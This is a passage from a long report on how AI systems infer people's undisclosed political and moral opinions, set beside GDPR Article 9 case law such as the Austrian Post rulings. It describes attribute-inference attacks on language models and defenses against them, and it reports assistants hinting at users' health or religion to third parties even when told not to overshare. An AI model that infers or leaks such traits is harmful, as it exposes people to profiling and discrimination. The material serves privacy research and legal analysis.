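Mühlhoff proposes collective versions of the GDPR's individual rights to see, correct and delete data. An organization representing disabled people, for instance, could ask a company what its models infer about them. If the answer showed a pattern of discrimination, the organization could demand that the company correct or delete the model. Regulators and class actions would help enforce these rights.

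A collective right to delete would address a weakness in individual deletion. If one volunteer deletes her profile, the model trained on it still works. Ogbogu notes that a language model spreads information across its parameters, so there may be no separate record to remove, and that attempts to edit information out often leave recoverable traces. But the right could be misused. A religious organization might try to suppress an accurate finding that its members disagree with its leaders about assisted dying. Limiting the right to models that companies use to treat people differently would reduce this risk.

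Mühlhoff would also restrict what companies can do with a model after training it. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) give the example of patients who agree to let researchers use their medical data. They see a gap in European law that would let others reuse the data once they are anonymous, or a model trained on them, to set insurance premiums or screen job applicants. In a talk at the University of Oxford, they proposed limiting the purposes for which both the training data and the model can be used.

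Mühlhoff's version would require a company to state who would use a model and for what, and to get approval before training it. The reading app could build a model to recommend books but couldn't sell it to employers. The rule would protect Carla even if she never learned the model existed. It would also help the developer of the assisted dying survey credibly promise that nobody would later use its model to screen job applicants.

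The rule would be less effective against simple findings. Once an employer knows that readers of religious books tend to oppose assisted dying, it can guess what Carla thinks without the app's model. The rule would also be hard to apply to general-purpose language models, which companies build to do thousands of things. A company could list "answering questions" as the purpose and still have a model that can guess people's politics.

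Ogbogu would require companies that deploy such models on a large scale to test whether the models can infer political views and other sensitive traits from ordinary conversations. Many models probably can to some extent, so this ability alone couldn't be grounds for a ban. A regulator could instead forbid particular uses, such as ranking job applicants by their predicted politics, and use the test results to decide which companies to inspect first.

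## How accurately can undisclosed opinions be predicted?

To test whether a model can infer people's politics, researchers or regulators need people whose politics they already know. Researchers usually find people who have disclosed a trait somewhere, hide the disclosure from the model, give it other texts or data from the same people, and compare its guesses with the disclosures.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, describe such a test formally for language models. Each of *N* people has a text *t* and a true trait *y*. The attacker puts the text into a prompt *P*(*t*) that asks for the trait, and the model *M* returns a guess, *ŷ* = *M*(*P*(*t*)). For a single trait, the score is

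accuracy = (number of people for whom *ŷ* = *y*) / *N*

The attacker doesn't retrain the model, and can only improve the score by choosing a better model or prompt.

Accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other, because a program that always gives the common answer will score well. Many researchers therefore report F1, which combines precision and recall for each label. Suppose 40 of 100 people oppose a proposal, and a model labels 50 people as opponents, 30 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of people labeled opponents who really are opponents, is 30/50, or 60%. Its recall, the share of actual opponents it identified, is 30/40, or 75%. F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. Researchers usually average the F1 scores for the two sides. If the sides are equal in size, tossing a coin scores about 0.5.

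### Likes, follows and faces

In 2013 the psychologist Michal Kosinski and two colleagues published a study of what Facebook Likes reveal. According to a summary from the Data Science Lab, their model correctly distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. This figure is an AUC, the chance that the model's scores put one random Democrat and one random Republican in the right order. Classifying people one at a time is harder, and a model with this AUC would classify about 77% of them correctly if the two groups were equal in size and their scores followed bell curves of the same width.

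Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Your Stance is Exposed!*, studied opinions on particular issues instead of party. They used a public collection of tweets about abortion, feminism, atheism, climate change and Hillary Clinton. Other researchers had labeled each tweet as for, against or neither. For about 2,300 of the accounts that posted these tweets, Aldayel and Magdy could also collect other activity. They trained a simple program on 1,969 of the tweets and tested it on 906.

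The accounts a person followed, or what they had liked, predicted their opinion about as accurately as the text of their tweet on the subject. The text alone gave an F1 of 69.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, followed accounts alone gave 71.4, and likes alone gave 71.3. Combining the text with the accounts and websites the person interacted with gave the best result, 72.5.

Kosinski later ran more than a million social media profile photos through ordinary facial recognition software, as he described in an interview for Stanford (Simmons, 2021). The software distinguished liberals from conservatives 72% of the time, compared with 55% for human judges and 50% for guessing. Kosinski points out that a profile photo also shows style, grooming and how people choose to present themselves, and he doesn't attribute the result to bone structure.

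All these methods needed a large set of people with known views to learn from, but language models don't. Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model given only a prompt could infer traits such as location, age and income from online comments. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test on Reddit-style texts from that research. Accuracy averaged 65% across eight traits, which didn't include political opinion, and ranged from 50% for age to 89% for gender.

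### Guessing party from ordinary posts

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* filled that gap in March 2026. The researchers tested GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 3,511 members of Debate.org who had named their party on the site, and on 1,992 Reddit users. Reddit has no field for party, so they chose users whose comments were well received in either the r/Conservative or the r/democrats community. They then removed everything these users had written in the two communities and joined each person's comments in any other community into one text.

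A single text gave the models little information. Llama's F1 score on Reddit was 0.534, hardly better than random guessing. The models did much better when the researchers combined guesses about several texts by the same person. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| What GPT-4o had to go on | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text on any subject | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| A person's non-political texts, combined | 0.685 | 0.799 |
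| A person's political texts, combined | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Combining predictions from several texts by the same person helps because mistakes partly cancel out. If a model classifies 62% of texts correctly and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over nine texts by the same person would be right about 77% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, since a Democrat who writes like a Republican probably does so repeatedly. But combining texts may still help explain why Reddit users were easier to classify than Debate.org users, as they had an average of 23 texts each, compared with six.

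The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's F1 was around 0.5 for guesses with the lowest confidence rating and above 0.8 for those with the highest. Taking a vote among only the most confident guesses usually worked best, even though this meant using about 30% of a person's texts on Debate.org. Someone prying into people's opinions could likewise rely on the confident guesses and skip people for whom the model's confidence is low.

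Predictions were better for some subjects than for others. On Debate.org, the F1 score was 0.742 for texts about religion, nearly as high as for texts about politics, and 0.698 for texts about science. Scores were lower for sports, fashion and films. Words associated with confident predictions included "Tesla" in discussions of cars and "Taylor Swift" in discussions of music. Democrats used some of these words more often, but both sides used others, such as "abortion", about equally often, so the models must also have used the context.

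Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably predict more accurately from the same texts. But the people studied had announced their party or won approval in a partisan community, so their everyday writing may contain more political signals than that of someone who avoids politics.

### A left-right direction inside X's recommender

A company can also end up with information about its users' politics without trying to predict them. X represents each account as an embedding, a list of 256 numbers, and recommends accounts to follow by comparing the numbers for two accounts as a latent factor model does.

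*Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) reconstructs the positions that X's system uses internally, which the researchers could not see. Between January 2023 and May 2024, 682 volunteers in France used a browser extension that recorded more than 2.5 million recommendations. The researchers then searched for the positions that best explained which accounts X had recommended to whom, given what X has published about its system. On held-out data, the reconstruction distinguished recommended accounts from others with an AUC of 0.70, well above chance (0.5) but far from perfect (1.0).

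Left-right scores were available for 8,249 of the 26,509 accounts. The direction in the embedding that best matched these scores had a correlation of 0.887 with them, so an account's position along that direction explains about 79% of the variation in the scores. The best correlations for age and gender were lower, at 0.562 and 0.384, and neither age nor gender explained the political pattern.

One weakness of this result is that the left-right scores were estimated from the members of parliament each account followed, calibrated with political surveys, rather than taken from people's own descriptions of themselves. The reconstruction also relied heavily on who followed whom, so part of the correlation may come from using similar data for the scores and the reconstruction.

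Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti largely avoid this problem in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* (2026). They trained a recommender on the websites that nearly 40,000 French Twitter users had linked to, without giving it any information about follows or politics. The recommender, a latent factor model, learned 12 numbers for each user and each website. One of the 12 was high for people on the left, and another for people on the right. The same two numbers could also be used to identify left-wing and right-wing news outlets, which other researchers had classified separately.

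As with Community Notes, the numbers came to reflect users' politics because people with similar politics behave alike. For example, those who share one left-wing site tend to share others. But every user in this experiment followed several politicians, and the pattern would probably be weaker among people with little interest in politics.

### What chatbots infer about their users

A chatbot can also pick up clues about its users by accident. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?* (2026) describes experiments in which GPT-5 and other models inferred users' ethnicity from their names and their gender from the sports they played. These inferences affected the models' career advice, making them more likely to suggest nursing instead of medicine to someone who did ballet than to someone who wrestled.

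The inferred gender may not have caused this difference, because the model might associate ballet itself with nursing. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examines whether answers change because of the traits a model infers or because of other features of the conversation. The choice of clue also matters. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares six ways of signaling a user's background, including typical names and real chat histories. It treats the histories as the most realistic, since a chatbot has one whenever the user has already sent a message. A test that relies on names may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary use.

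Chat histories also contain an unusual amount of personal information. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) notes that people tell chatbots about their work, relationships and health over many turns, while search logs contain short, separate queries. Companies that sell advertising in chatbots have a commercial reason to use this information. These experiments show that a model can change its advice because of clues that users never meant as information about themselves. They concern traits such as gender and ethnicity, though, so they don't show how often a chatbot would correctly infer Ana's opposition to advance consent.

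An assistant that acts for its user can also reveal what it knows about that user to other people. *InferPriv*, published in October 2026 by Huang, Fu and colleagues, tests this with invented users. Each assistant has a memory that includes records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, Judaism or money trouble, and it replies to a routine message about a hotel, a flight or a dinner. Another model reads only the reply and tries to guess the fact. In one example, an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. It never mentions diabetes, but the recipient could easily infer it.

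The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of five replies exposed the fact. The figures for guesses count only the reader's first guess, and Huang and colleagues subtracted the correct guesses the reader made when the memory didn't contain the fact.

| Assistant | Guessed, ordinary instructions | Named outright, told not to overshare | Guessed, told not to overshare |
|---|---|---|---|
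| GPT-6.1-Sol | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

Telling the assistant not to overshare reduced the share of replies that met all the user's practical needs by at most 2.3 percentage points. The instruction was much better at stopping assistants from naming the fact than from hinting at it. Under this instruction, removing the name of the condition or religion from the memory made almost no difference to GPT-6.1-Sol, whose rate was 20.6% without the name and 21.0% with it.

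Huang and colleagues included religion but not political opinion. An assistant could expose its user's politics in much the same way, for example by asking a dinner host not to seat the user near a particular campaigner.

### When few people hold the view

Most tests of political inference use about equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Many opinions are held by far less than half the population, and when an opinion is rare, a model that works well on a balanced test can be wrong about most of the people it flags as holding it.

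Suppose 5% of 10,000 employees think assisted dying should be available to any adult who asks, whether or not they are ill. A model correctly classifies 90% of those who hold this view and 90% of those who don't. It flags 450 of the 500 who hold the view, but also 950 of the 9,500 who don't. Of the 1,400 people flagged, 68% don't hold the view.

The same model would look much better or worse depending on how common the view is:

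| Share who hold the view | People flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| 20% | 2,600 | 800 | 31% |
| 5% | 1,400 | 950 | 68% |
| 1% | 1,080 | 990 | 92% |

People might still use the model despite these errors. A flagged employee has a 32% chance of holding the view, more than six times the average, which may be good enough for an advertiser. An employer that wanted to get rid of everyone with this opinion could dismiss all 1,400 flagged employees, which would remove 90% of the people who hold it, along with 950 who don't.

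Rare views are also hard to measure for a developer that only wants a group total. If it counted the flags, it would report that 14% of people held the view, nearly three times the real figure. If it knew that 90% of people who hold the view are flagged, along with 10% of those who don't, it could calculate the real figure as (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. But these rates may differ between groups, and the developer would need real answers from each group to measure them.

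### From party to a single moral question

Party preference is the best-studied case, partly because people who have stated theirs are easy to find. But knowing someone's party gives developers only limited help in predicting that person's view on a specific issue, such as assisted dying.

Suppose that 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support advance consent, and that a model predicts party correctly 80% of the time. If it labels someone a Democrat and therefore predicts support, it will be right 62% of the time (0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30). This assumes that the parties are equal in size and that the model's mistakes are unrelated to people's views on consent. Even if the model always predicted party correctly, its predictions of support would be right only 70% of the time.

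Aldayel and Magdy's results give some idea of how well more direct methods work. Their best F1 was 73.5 for atheism and 68.2 for Hillary Clinton, but only 65.5 for abortion and 61.2 for feminism. Each of these is the highest of ten results, and the abortion test had just 199 tweets, so the scores may overstate the method's accuracy. On climate change, the training data contained 176 tweets on one side and only eight on the other, and the program mostly predicted the more common opinion. The overall score of 72.5 is higher than most single-topic scores, probably because it pools topics on which opinion leaned in different directions.

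Even here, the predictions seem to have depended partly on which party people supported. Following the Democrats, Barack Obama or Hillary Clinton counted as evidence of support for legal abortion, while following the March for Life counted as evidence against it. A Democrat who opposes abortion but doesn't follow any campaign on the subject would be easy to misclassify. Aldayel and Magdy's most accurate program also had no option for "neither", so it attributed an opinion to everyone, including people whose tweets expressed none.

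Elicitation inference has an advantage on moral questions because it starts from people's answers to similar questions. STUMP's reported accuracy on individual statements of this kind is 75 to 80%. But the participants in those tests had agreed to join a consultation, and the researchers checked the predictions against votes the participants had chosen to cast. Someone who skips a question about abortion may differ from those who answer it.

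The same problem affects the social media studies. The Debate.org members had named their party, the Reddit users had joined in partisan discussions, and the Edinburgh accounts had all tweeted about the topic. Aldayel and Magdy ignored the tweets of people who had posted, but the university's summary, the Bayes Centre's *AI & Social Media*, says the method can predict the views of "silent users" who rarely or never post. People who never post may follow and like different things, or do so less often.

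The closest test was an earlier study that Aldayel and Magdy describe, which used people's interactions on Twitter to predict their attitudes to Muslims after the 2015 Paris attacks. Its predictions were right 88% of the time even for users who had never discussed the subject before. Those users hadn't yet disclosed their opinions at the time of the interactions, but they did so soon afterwards. Testing opinions that people keep to themselves would require a confidential survey linked to their online activity, and the people with the most to hide would be the least likely to take part.

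### Rewriting text and removing politics from a model

There is fairly little research on defenses against inference. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or direct leaks of chats, while less than 8% covered the remaining threats, including inference.

One defense is to rewrite a post before publishing it. Yan and colleagues' method, TRACE, finds the words that a model pays most attention to when it guesses a trait, asks a model to explain the guess step by step, and rewrites the parts that revealed the trait. On synthetic comments, this cut GPT-4o's accuracy at guessing traits from 71% to 28%. A language model judged the rewritten texts for meaning, readability and invented details, and scored them between 81% and 87%, depending on which model rewrote them.

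The benefit of rewriting depends on the trait. In a test with another model, rewriting reduced correct guesses of location from 74% to 7%, but correct guesses of income only from 51% to 41%. There are thousands of possible locations and only a few income bands, so a poorly informed guess about income still has a fair chance of being right. The same is true of American party preference, which also has few categories.

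Shen and colleagues try to preserve what the writer wants to communicate and remove only the other clues. Their method reduced the average accuracy of guesses from 65% to 35% and scored 0.92 out of 1 for text quality. An older method protected people almost as well but scored 0.79 for quality. Shen and colleagues' rewriting did not make guesses about income any less accurate.

Neither team tested political opinions, which may be especially hard to hide. Someone could leave the Tesla out of a post about cars, but removing the opinion from a post that argues for assisted dying would defeat its purpose. Rewriting posts also doesn't change which accounts a person follows or which posts they like.

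Yan and colleagues have another method, which leaves the post as it is and adds a string of text at the end to make a model refuse to guess. With the small model Llama2-7B, this reduced accuracy from 54% to 2%. But finding a suitable string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI don't fully provide, and an attacker who noticed the string could delete it.

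Platforms can instead remove the political information from their own models. Suppose X described each account with only two numbers, one for left-right position and one for interest in gardening. Ana is at (0.9, 0.4). One account X could recommend to her shares her politics but has little interest in gardening, at (0.7, 0.2). Another has opposite politics but loves gardening, at (−0.8, 0.5). The first scores (0.9 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.71 and the second scores −0.52, so X would recommend the first. Without the left-right number, the scores are 0.08 and 0.20, so X would recommend the second.

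In the real embedding, the political direction is a mixture of all 256 numbers, and removing it once leaves traces. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore repeated the procedure until they found no statistically significant correlation with left-right position. They then generated 50 recommendations for each user with and without the political information. Removing it increased the political variety of the recommended accounts by about half a standard deviation. The subjects those accounts posted about stayed almost the same, with a similarity of 0.948 out of 1.

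This suggests that removing political information makes the recommendations only slightly worse, but accounts on similar subjects aren't necessarily as useful to people. The researchers couldn't test whether people would have followed the newly recommended accounts, which is what X would care about. Removing left-right position also changed the list of recommended accounts more than removing any other trait they tried. The method removes only linear patterns in the embedding, so a more complex program might still recover some of the political information.

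To find the political direction, the researchers needed estimates of thousands of users' politics, so a platform that copied their method would have to infer people's opinions in order to stop using them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest instead training the model so that it can't predict the leanings of politicians and parties, whose positions are already public. Faverjon and colleagues designed a milder version for their own recommender, which shrinks the political numbers by a chosen percentage so that a platform can balance accuracy against political influence.

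Removing a general-purpose language model's ability to infer people's politics would be much harder. Yan and colleagues point out that inference depends on the same reasoning that makes these models useful, so a developer can't weaken that reasoning without making the model less useful. The requests also look harmless, and models that refuse to explain how to build a bomb will often answer when asked what a stranger's comments suggest about that person.

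## Does European law protect an opinion that was only guessed?

Some of the guesses in Ana's row are wrong, which raises the question of whether data protection law covers them. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids organizations from processing special category data unless an exception applies. The ban covers a guess about Ana's views only if it is personal data about her and "reveals" a political opinion or philosophical belief.

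### Exam papers and residence permits

After failing an accountancy exam, Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, asked the institute that set it for all the data it held about him. The institute sent him some documents but withheld his exam script, arguing that it wasn't personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner agreed, but the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) that "any information" about a person includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. The information only has to be linked to the person by its content, purpose or effect. Both Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments on them met this test.

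An examiner's comment is a judgment of what a candidate knows, much as a predicted answer is a model's estimate of what Ana thinks. The comment is about the candidate even if it is wrong, as when an examiner misreads a good answer and writes "has not understood depreciation".

The developer's best counterargument is that it only wants to know what the group thinks. It could cite the same judgment, in which the CJEU contrasted an exam, which is meant to establish how one person performed, with a representative survey, which is meant to produce information that doesn't depend on that person. But information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect, and any one of these is enough. An entry saying that Ana has a 20% chance of supporting advance consent is about Ana by its content. The survey comparison fits the developer's published totals much better than it fits Ana's entry.

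The developer also couldn't avoid data protection law by replacing names with code numbers if it kept the list that links them. The institute's examiners may not have known whose script they were marking, but the script was still personal data because the institute could look up the candidate's number.

An earlier CJEU ruling, *YS* (2014), was narrower. Applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal documents in which officials had analyzed their cases. Mondaq's *Court of Justice Rules on the Definition of Personal Data* explains that the legal analysis could contain personal data but wasn't itself personal data. At most, it was information about how the authority had assessed and applied the law.

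By analogy, the 20% that STUMP produces for Ana is information about her, but the general formula it uses to turn votes into predictions isn't. *YS* may therefore limit how much of the method the developer has to show her, but it doesn't stop the guess from being personal data.

### How data can "reveal" an opinion

Lithuanian law required the heads of some organizations that received public money to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of these declarations online. They could include the name of a spouse or partner. If a man's declaration names his husband, any reader can infer his sexual orientation, even though he hasn't stated it.

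In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually called *OT*, the CJEU held that publishing such a name counts as processing special category data. The judges read "reveal" broadly, to include information that someone can deduce or work out by comparing records, because they thought a narrower reading would make the protection much less effective.

The next important case began when Germany's competition authority ordered Meta to stop combining Facebook accounts with data from other websites and apps without users' consent. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU ruled that linking a person's account with their visits to sites related to protected categories, such as a political party's website, falls under Article 9 if this allows protected information to be revealed. The rule applies even if the information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. A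 journalist who visits a party's website to report on it therefore gets the same protection as a supporter.

Both of these cases concerned data that could support an inference. In Ana's case, the developer has already made and recorded the inference, which makes it harder to argue that her data reveal nothing. The remaining doubt is whether the inference is probable enough. A husband's name makes a man's orientation nearly certain, whereas the model assigns a probability of only 80% to Ana's inferred opinion. In a 2024 case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon, the CJEU accepted that an order can be health data even though the customer may be buying for somebody else. Certainty therefore isn't required, but the Court didn't set a minimum probability.

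### The Austrian Post case

The closest precedent for Ana's row comes from Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, which also trades in addresses for marketing. From 2017 it estimated how interested people would be in advertising from each of five political parties, and called the results "party affinities".

Polling firms asked anonymous respondents whether they were interested in election advertising, and recorded details such as their age, education, income and place of residence. The company divided the population into marketing groups and used the polls and regional election results to estimate each group's interest in each party. It then assigned named people to the groups and gave each person their group's scores, which ran from "very low" to "very high". It stored the scores in a database with the person's name, address and date of birth.

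Suppose the figures suggested that retired men with vocational training in one rural district were receptive to the right-wing Freedom Party. A retired carpenter there would be assigned a "high" affinity for it even if he had always voted Green. This method is much cruder than elicitation inference, which at least starts from the person's own answers.

After press reports about the sale of these scores, the Austrian data protection authority opened an investigation in January 2019, and the next month it ordered the company to stop processing them. The company went to court, arguing that the scores described anonymous groups and that applying them to an individual produced only a supposition. If that counted as personal data, it said, nobody could publish election results, because readers can also use those to place people in groups of voters.

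Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the VwGH (2021), rejected the comparison because an analysis of election results contains no entry for any identified voter, whereas the company had attached a score to each name. The court also thought it irrelevant whether the scores were correct. By this reasoning, a published finding that people who want doctors to be free to refuse also tend to oppose advance consent isn't personal data about Ana. But if her employer reads the finding and writes "probably opposes advance consent" in her staff file, that note is personal data about her.

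The company's other main argument was that only something a person has said or done can "reveal" an opinion, a view the Austrian lawyer Rainer Knyrim had also defended. The VwGH, following an earlier judgment by Austria's Supreme Court, replied that Article 9 is meant to protect people from discrimination, which they can suffer because of opinions they are merely presumed to hold. Low scores counted too, since rejecting a party or being indifferent to it is also a political attitude.

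This stretches the word "reveal", because strictly speaking nobody can reveal an opinion that the carpenter doesn't hold. But the strict reading would oddly require the company to find out how the carpenter really votes before it could tell whether the law protected its record of him.

According to the court, Article 9 covers data if an average, objective outsider could recognize a person's political opinion from them, even indirectly. But the court accepted that data aren't covered merely because someone could draw vague conclusions from them about a person's politics.

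The judges thought this was clear enough not to refer the case to the CJEU, so their ruling doesn't bind courts in other countries. But the CJEU has since said in the Meta case that the information needn't be correct, which supports the Austrian view. The European Data Protection Supervisor's reprimand of the European Commission over its ads on X also supports it.

### From €18 million to €13 million

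The authority had also fined the company, and that dispute lasted almost seven years. GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling* sets out the sequence:

| Date | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | The data protection authority fines the company | €18 million |
| Later | The Federal Administrative Court ends the penalty proceedings | None |
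| Later | The VwGH overturns that decision and sends the case back | To be decided again |
| December 2024 | The Federal Administrative Court confirms the violations but finds mitigating circumstances | €16 million |
| June 2026 | The VwGH confirms that party affinities fall under Article 9 and fixes the amount | €13 million |

The company had profiled about 2.2 million people, so the final fine comes to roughly €6 per person. Only part of that was for guessing people's opinions, because the fine also covered the company's unlawful use of data on how often people received parcels.

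The company's data protection staff had reviewed the affinities but wrongly decided that they weren't personal data, so they never checked whether Article 9 applied. The VwGH (2026) still considered this grossly negligent, although it counted the review in the company's favor when setting the fine. A survey developer could easily make the same mistake by reasoning that, since it only wants totals, the guesses in the rows aren't about anybody.

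One man who discovered his score sued the company. He was offended that it had recorded him as receptive to advertising from the Freedom Party, although it hadn't passed his score to anyone. The Austrian courts ordered the company to stop processing the score. He also asked for €1,000 in compensation, and the Supreme Court referred the question of compensation to the CJEU.

In May 2023 the CJEU ruled in his case, C-300/21, that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant must have suffered damage because of the breach, but the damage doesn't have to be financial, and national courts can't require it to reach a minimum level of seriousness. This helps someone who finds out about a guess and is upset by it. Ana has never heard of the guesses in her row, so she would have trouble showing that they had caused her any damage. In practice she would depend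 on a regulator to enforce the ban.

### Whether moral views are philosophical beliefs

Österreichische Post lost another set of cases, about guesses that did not involve a political party. It had bought data from a supplier that sorted Austrian society into ten "milieus", such as conservatives, hedonists and postmaterialists. Statisticians had combined surveys with address data to estimate how likely the residents of each building were to belong to each milieu, and the company then linked each building's scores to the people who lived there.

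In 2019, a woman asked the company what information it held about her. Her highest score was 23.55%, for "postmaterialist", a group described in the case as cosmopolitan, socially engaged and critical of globalization. By the company's own figures, there was about a 76% chance that she belonged to a different group.

The company argued that this was a lifestyle category, and that a philosophical belief requires a firm inner conviction, which other people can't simply attribute to somebody. The VwGH (2024) ruled that it made no difference whether she held the belief. The German version of the GDPR uses the term *weltanschauliche* beliefs, meaning beliefs that belong to a worldview. Notes to an Austrian equality law describe a worldview as a religious, ideological or political guiding conception of life and the world as a meaningful whole. The judges found that her top score, combined with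 her low scores for "conservative" (5.72%) and "traditional" (2.82%), revealed a worldview clearly enough. Three weeks later the VwGH (2024) reached the same conclusion about a man who scored 33.74% for "digital individualist".

These rulings are broad. Digital individualists are described as "always looking for new experiences", which isn't obviously a philosophy. But if a score of 23.55% is enough to reveal a belief, the 80% in Ana's row can hardly be too uncertain.

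It is less clear that a single view on assisted dying counts as a philosophical belief. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of Diane Pretty, a terminally ill British woman who wanted her husband to be able to help her die without being prosecuted. The judges didn't doubt that she held firm views on assisted suicide, but said that not every opinion or conviction is a belief protected by the European Convention's article on religion and belief. Because that article concerns the freedom to live by a belief rather than who may record it, the decision is only weak evidence on this question.

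The developer would gain little from the argument anyway. Parliaments debate and vote on assisted dying, so a view on it is very probably a political opinion, and in some people it also suggests a religion. The distinction matters more for moral questions that no party campaigns on. For example, a single predicted answer to a survey statement such as "It is wrong to comfort a dying relative with a lie" may fall outside Article 9, though it would still be personal data. Hundreds of such answers for one person could easily amount to a worldview, just as the milieu scores did.

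### Numbers that nobody reads

Under the GDPR, storing, ordering, using or disclosing the data in Ana's row counts as processing, even if it is automated and nobody looks at the row. Deleting the row the same afternoon would shorten the processing but wouldn't undo it. Österreichische Post had erased its milieu data by November 2019, and the VwGH still upheld the finding that it had violated the woman's rights.

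A harder problem is that the model doesn't only produce readable predictions. It also gives Ana two numbers, −1.5 and 0.4, that have no labels. The rulings suggest roughly the following answers for what the developer holds:

| What the developer holds | Is it personal data? | Does it reveal a protected opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's email address | Yes | Not normally |
| Her 20 answers | Yes | Very probably |
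| The entry "20% likely to support advance consent" in her row | Yes | Probably |
| Her own numbers, −1.5 and 0.4 | Yes, if linked to her | Unsettled |
| The statement's numbers, 0.8 and −0.5 | No | No |
| The estimate that 38% of participants would support advance consent | Usually not | No |

An average outsider would learn nothing from "−1.5" alone, but the meaning of a record can come from another source. In the milieu case, the judges used the supplier's description to interpret the word "postmaterialist", despite the company's objection. By that logic, a number could reveal an opinion if people can readily find out what it stands for.

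The rater factors in Community Notes are a good candidate for protection, since anyone can recompute them and researchers already interpret them as left or right. X's lack of interest in its contributors' politics wouldn't help it much, because the CJEU said in the Meta case that the ban on processing data that reveals political opinions doesn't depend on the company's aim.

An outsider would find it harder to recognize a political opinion in the 256 numbers that X's recommender uses for each account. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could find the left-right direction in them only with volunteers' help and separate estimates of people's politics. X could do it more easily with its own data. None of the judgments described here concerned a number whose political meaning nobody had yet worked out, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

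Similar doubts apply to a chatbot that infers Ana's politics during a conversation and adjusts its answer without storing the inference. Using an inference for a few seconds probably counts as processing, but Ana would have to prove that the model had made one. If a model has never been given anything about her, it holds no guess for the law to protect, even if it could guess her politics when asked. Ogbogu makes the related criticism that some American privacy proposals now cover inferred data but still depend on identifiable pieces of information.

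### If anything can reveal an opinion

These broad readings are open to Solove's objection that almost all personal data become sensitive if the law treats any data that could support a sensitive guess as sensitive. His October 2026 essay cites an overview of 327 studies in which researchers inferred traits including politics, religion, health and sexual orientation. People's food and clothing can suggest their religion, and their choice of restaurants can suggest their politics. Because researchers keep discovering new inferences, nobody can draw up a final list of the data that allow them.

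In *The law of everything*, Purtova (2018) had already argued something similar about the wider category of personal data. As devices record more of daily life and analysts find more uses for the data, nearly any information can come to relate to somebody through its purpose or effect. Solove's version has harsher consequences because Article 9 bans processing by default.

If the name of a man's husband counts as sensitive data under Article 9 because readers can deduce the man's sexual orientation from it, a supermarket's loyalty-card receipts might count too, because an analyst could deduce a customer's religion from a long record of buying halal meat. The supermarket would then need one of Article 9's exceptions just to keep its receipts.

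One reply is to separate a guess from the data behind it. Austria's Supreme Court pointed out that the man who sued the postal company objected to the political affinity it had attached to him, not to its use of his address or sex as such. The court left open whether Article 9 also covers the earlier step, in which a company processes ordinary details to work out someone's politics. If it does, whether those details count as special category data would depend on the purpose of the processing. An address used to deliver a parcel would be ordinary data until the company also used it to predict a vote. The supermarket's receipts would likewise be ordinary data until someone used them to sort customers by religion.

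That would be a workable rule, but under the CJEU's judgments, purpose isn't always decisive. The Lithuanian ethics commission wanted to prevent corruption and had no interest in anyone's sexual orientation, yet the spouses' names still fell under Article 9. So a company's purpose may make ordinary data special category data, but data that reveals something sensitive can still qualify when the purpose is innocent.

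Context could also help decide whether Article 9 applies. The Lithuanian names appeared online, where anyone could see them beside the name of the person making the declaration. The websites in the Meta case related to protected subjects, which most websites people visit don't. When Österreichische Post asked the VwGH to consider the context of its affinities, the court replied that this couldn't help a company that had sold them to political parties, but it didn't say that context never matters. It had also agreed that vague conclusions aren't enough. A record of buying one packet of halal meat might therefore fall outside Article 9, even if ten years of receipts didn't.

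These replies make Solove's conclusion less drastic, but he still has a good point. A limit that depends on what outsiders can recognize will move as their tools improve. Language models already identify people's political parties much better from many posts than from one, so an archive of harmless-looking comments could become special category data even if nobody adds to it. A company that holds such an archive can't be sure which rules will apply to it from one year to the next.

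That uncertainty is little help to the developer of the assisted dying survey. The developer deliberately predicts people's opinions on a political question and stores each prediction linked to the person's email address. Unless legislators narrow Article 9 or courts retreat from these rulings, the developer should assume that the ban applies and look for an exception.

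## Could a developer lawfully infer opinions to guide an AI system?

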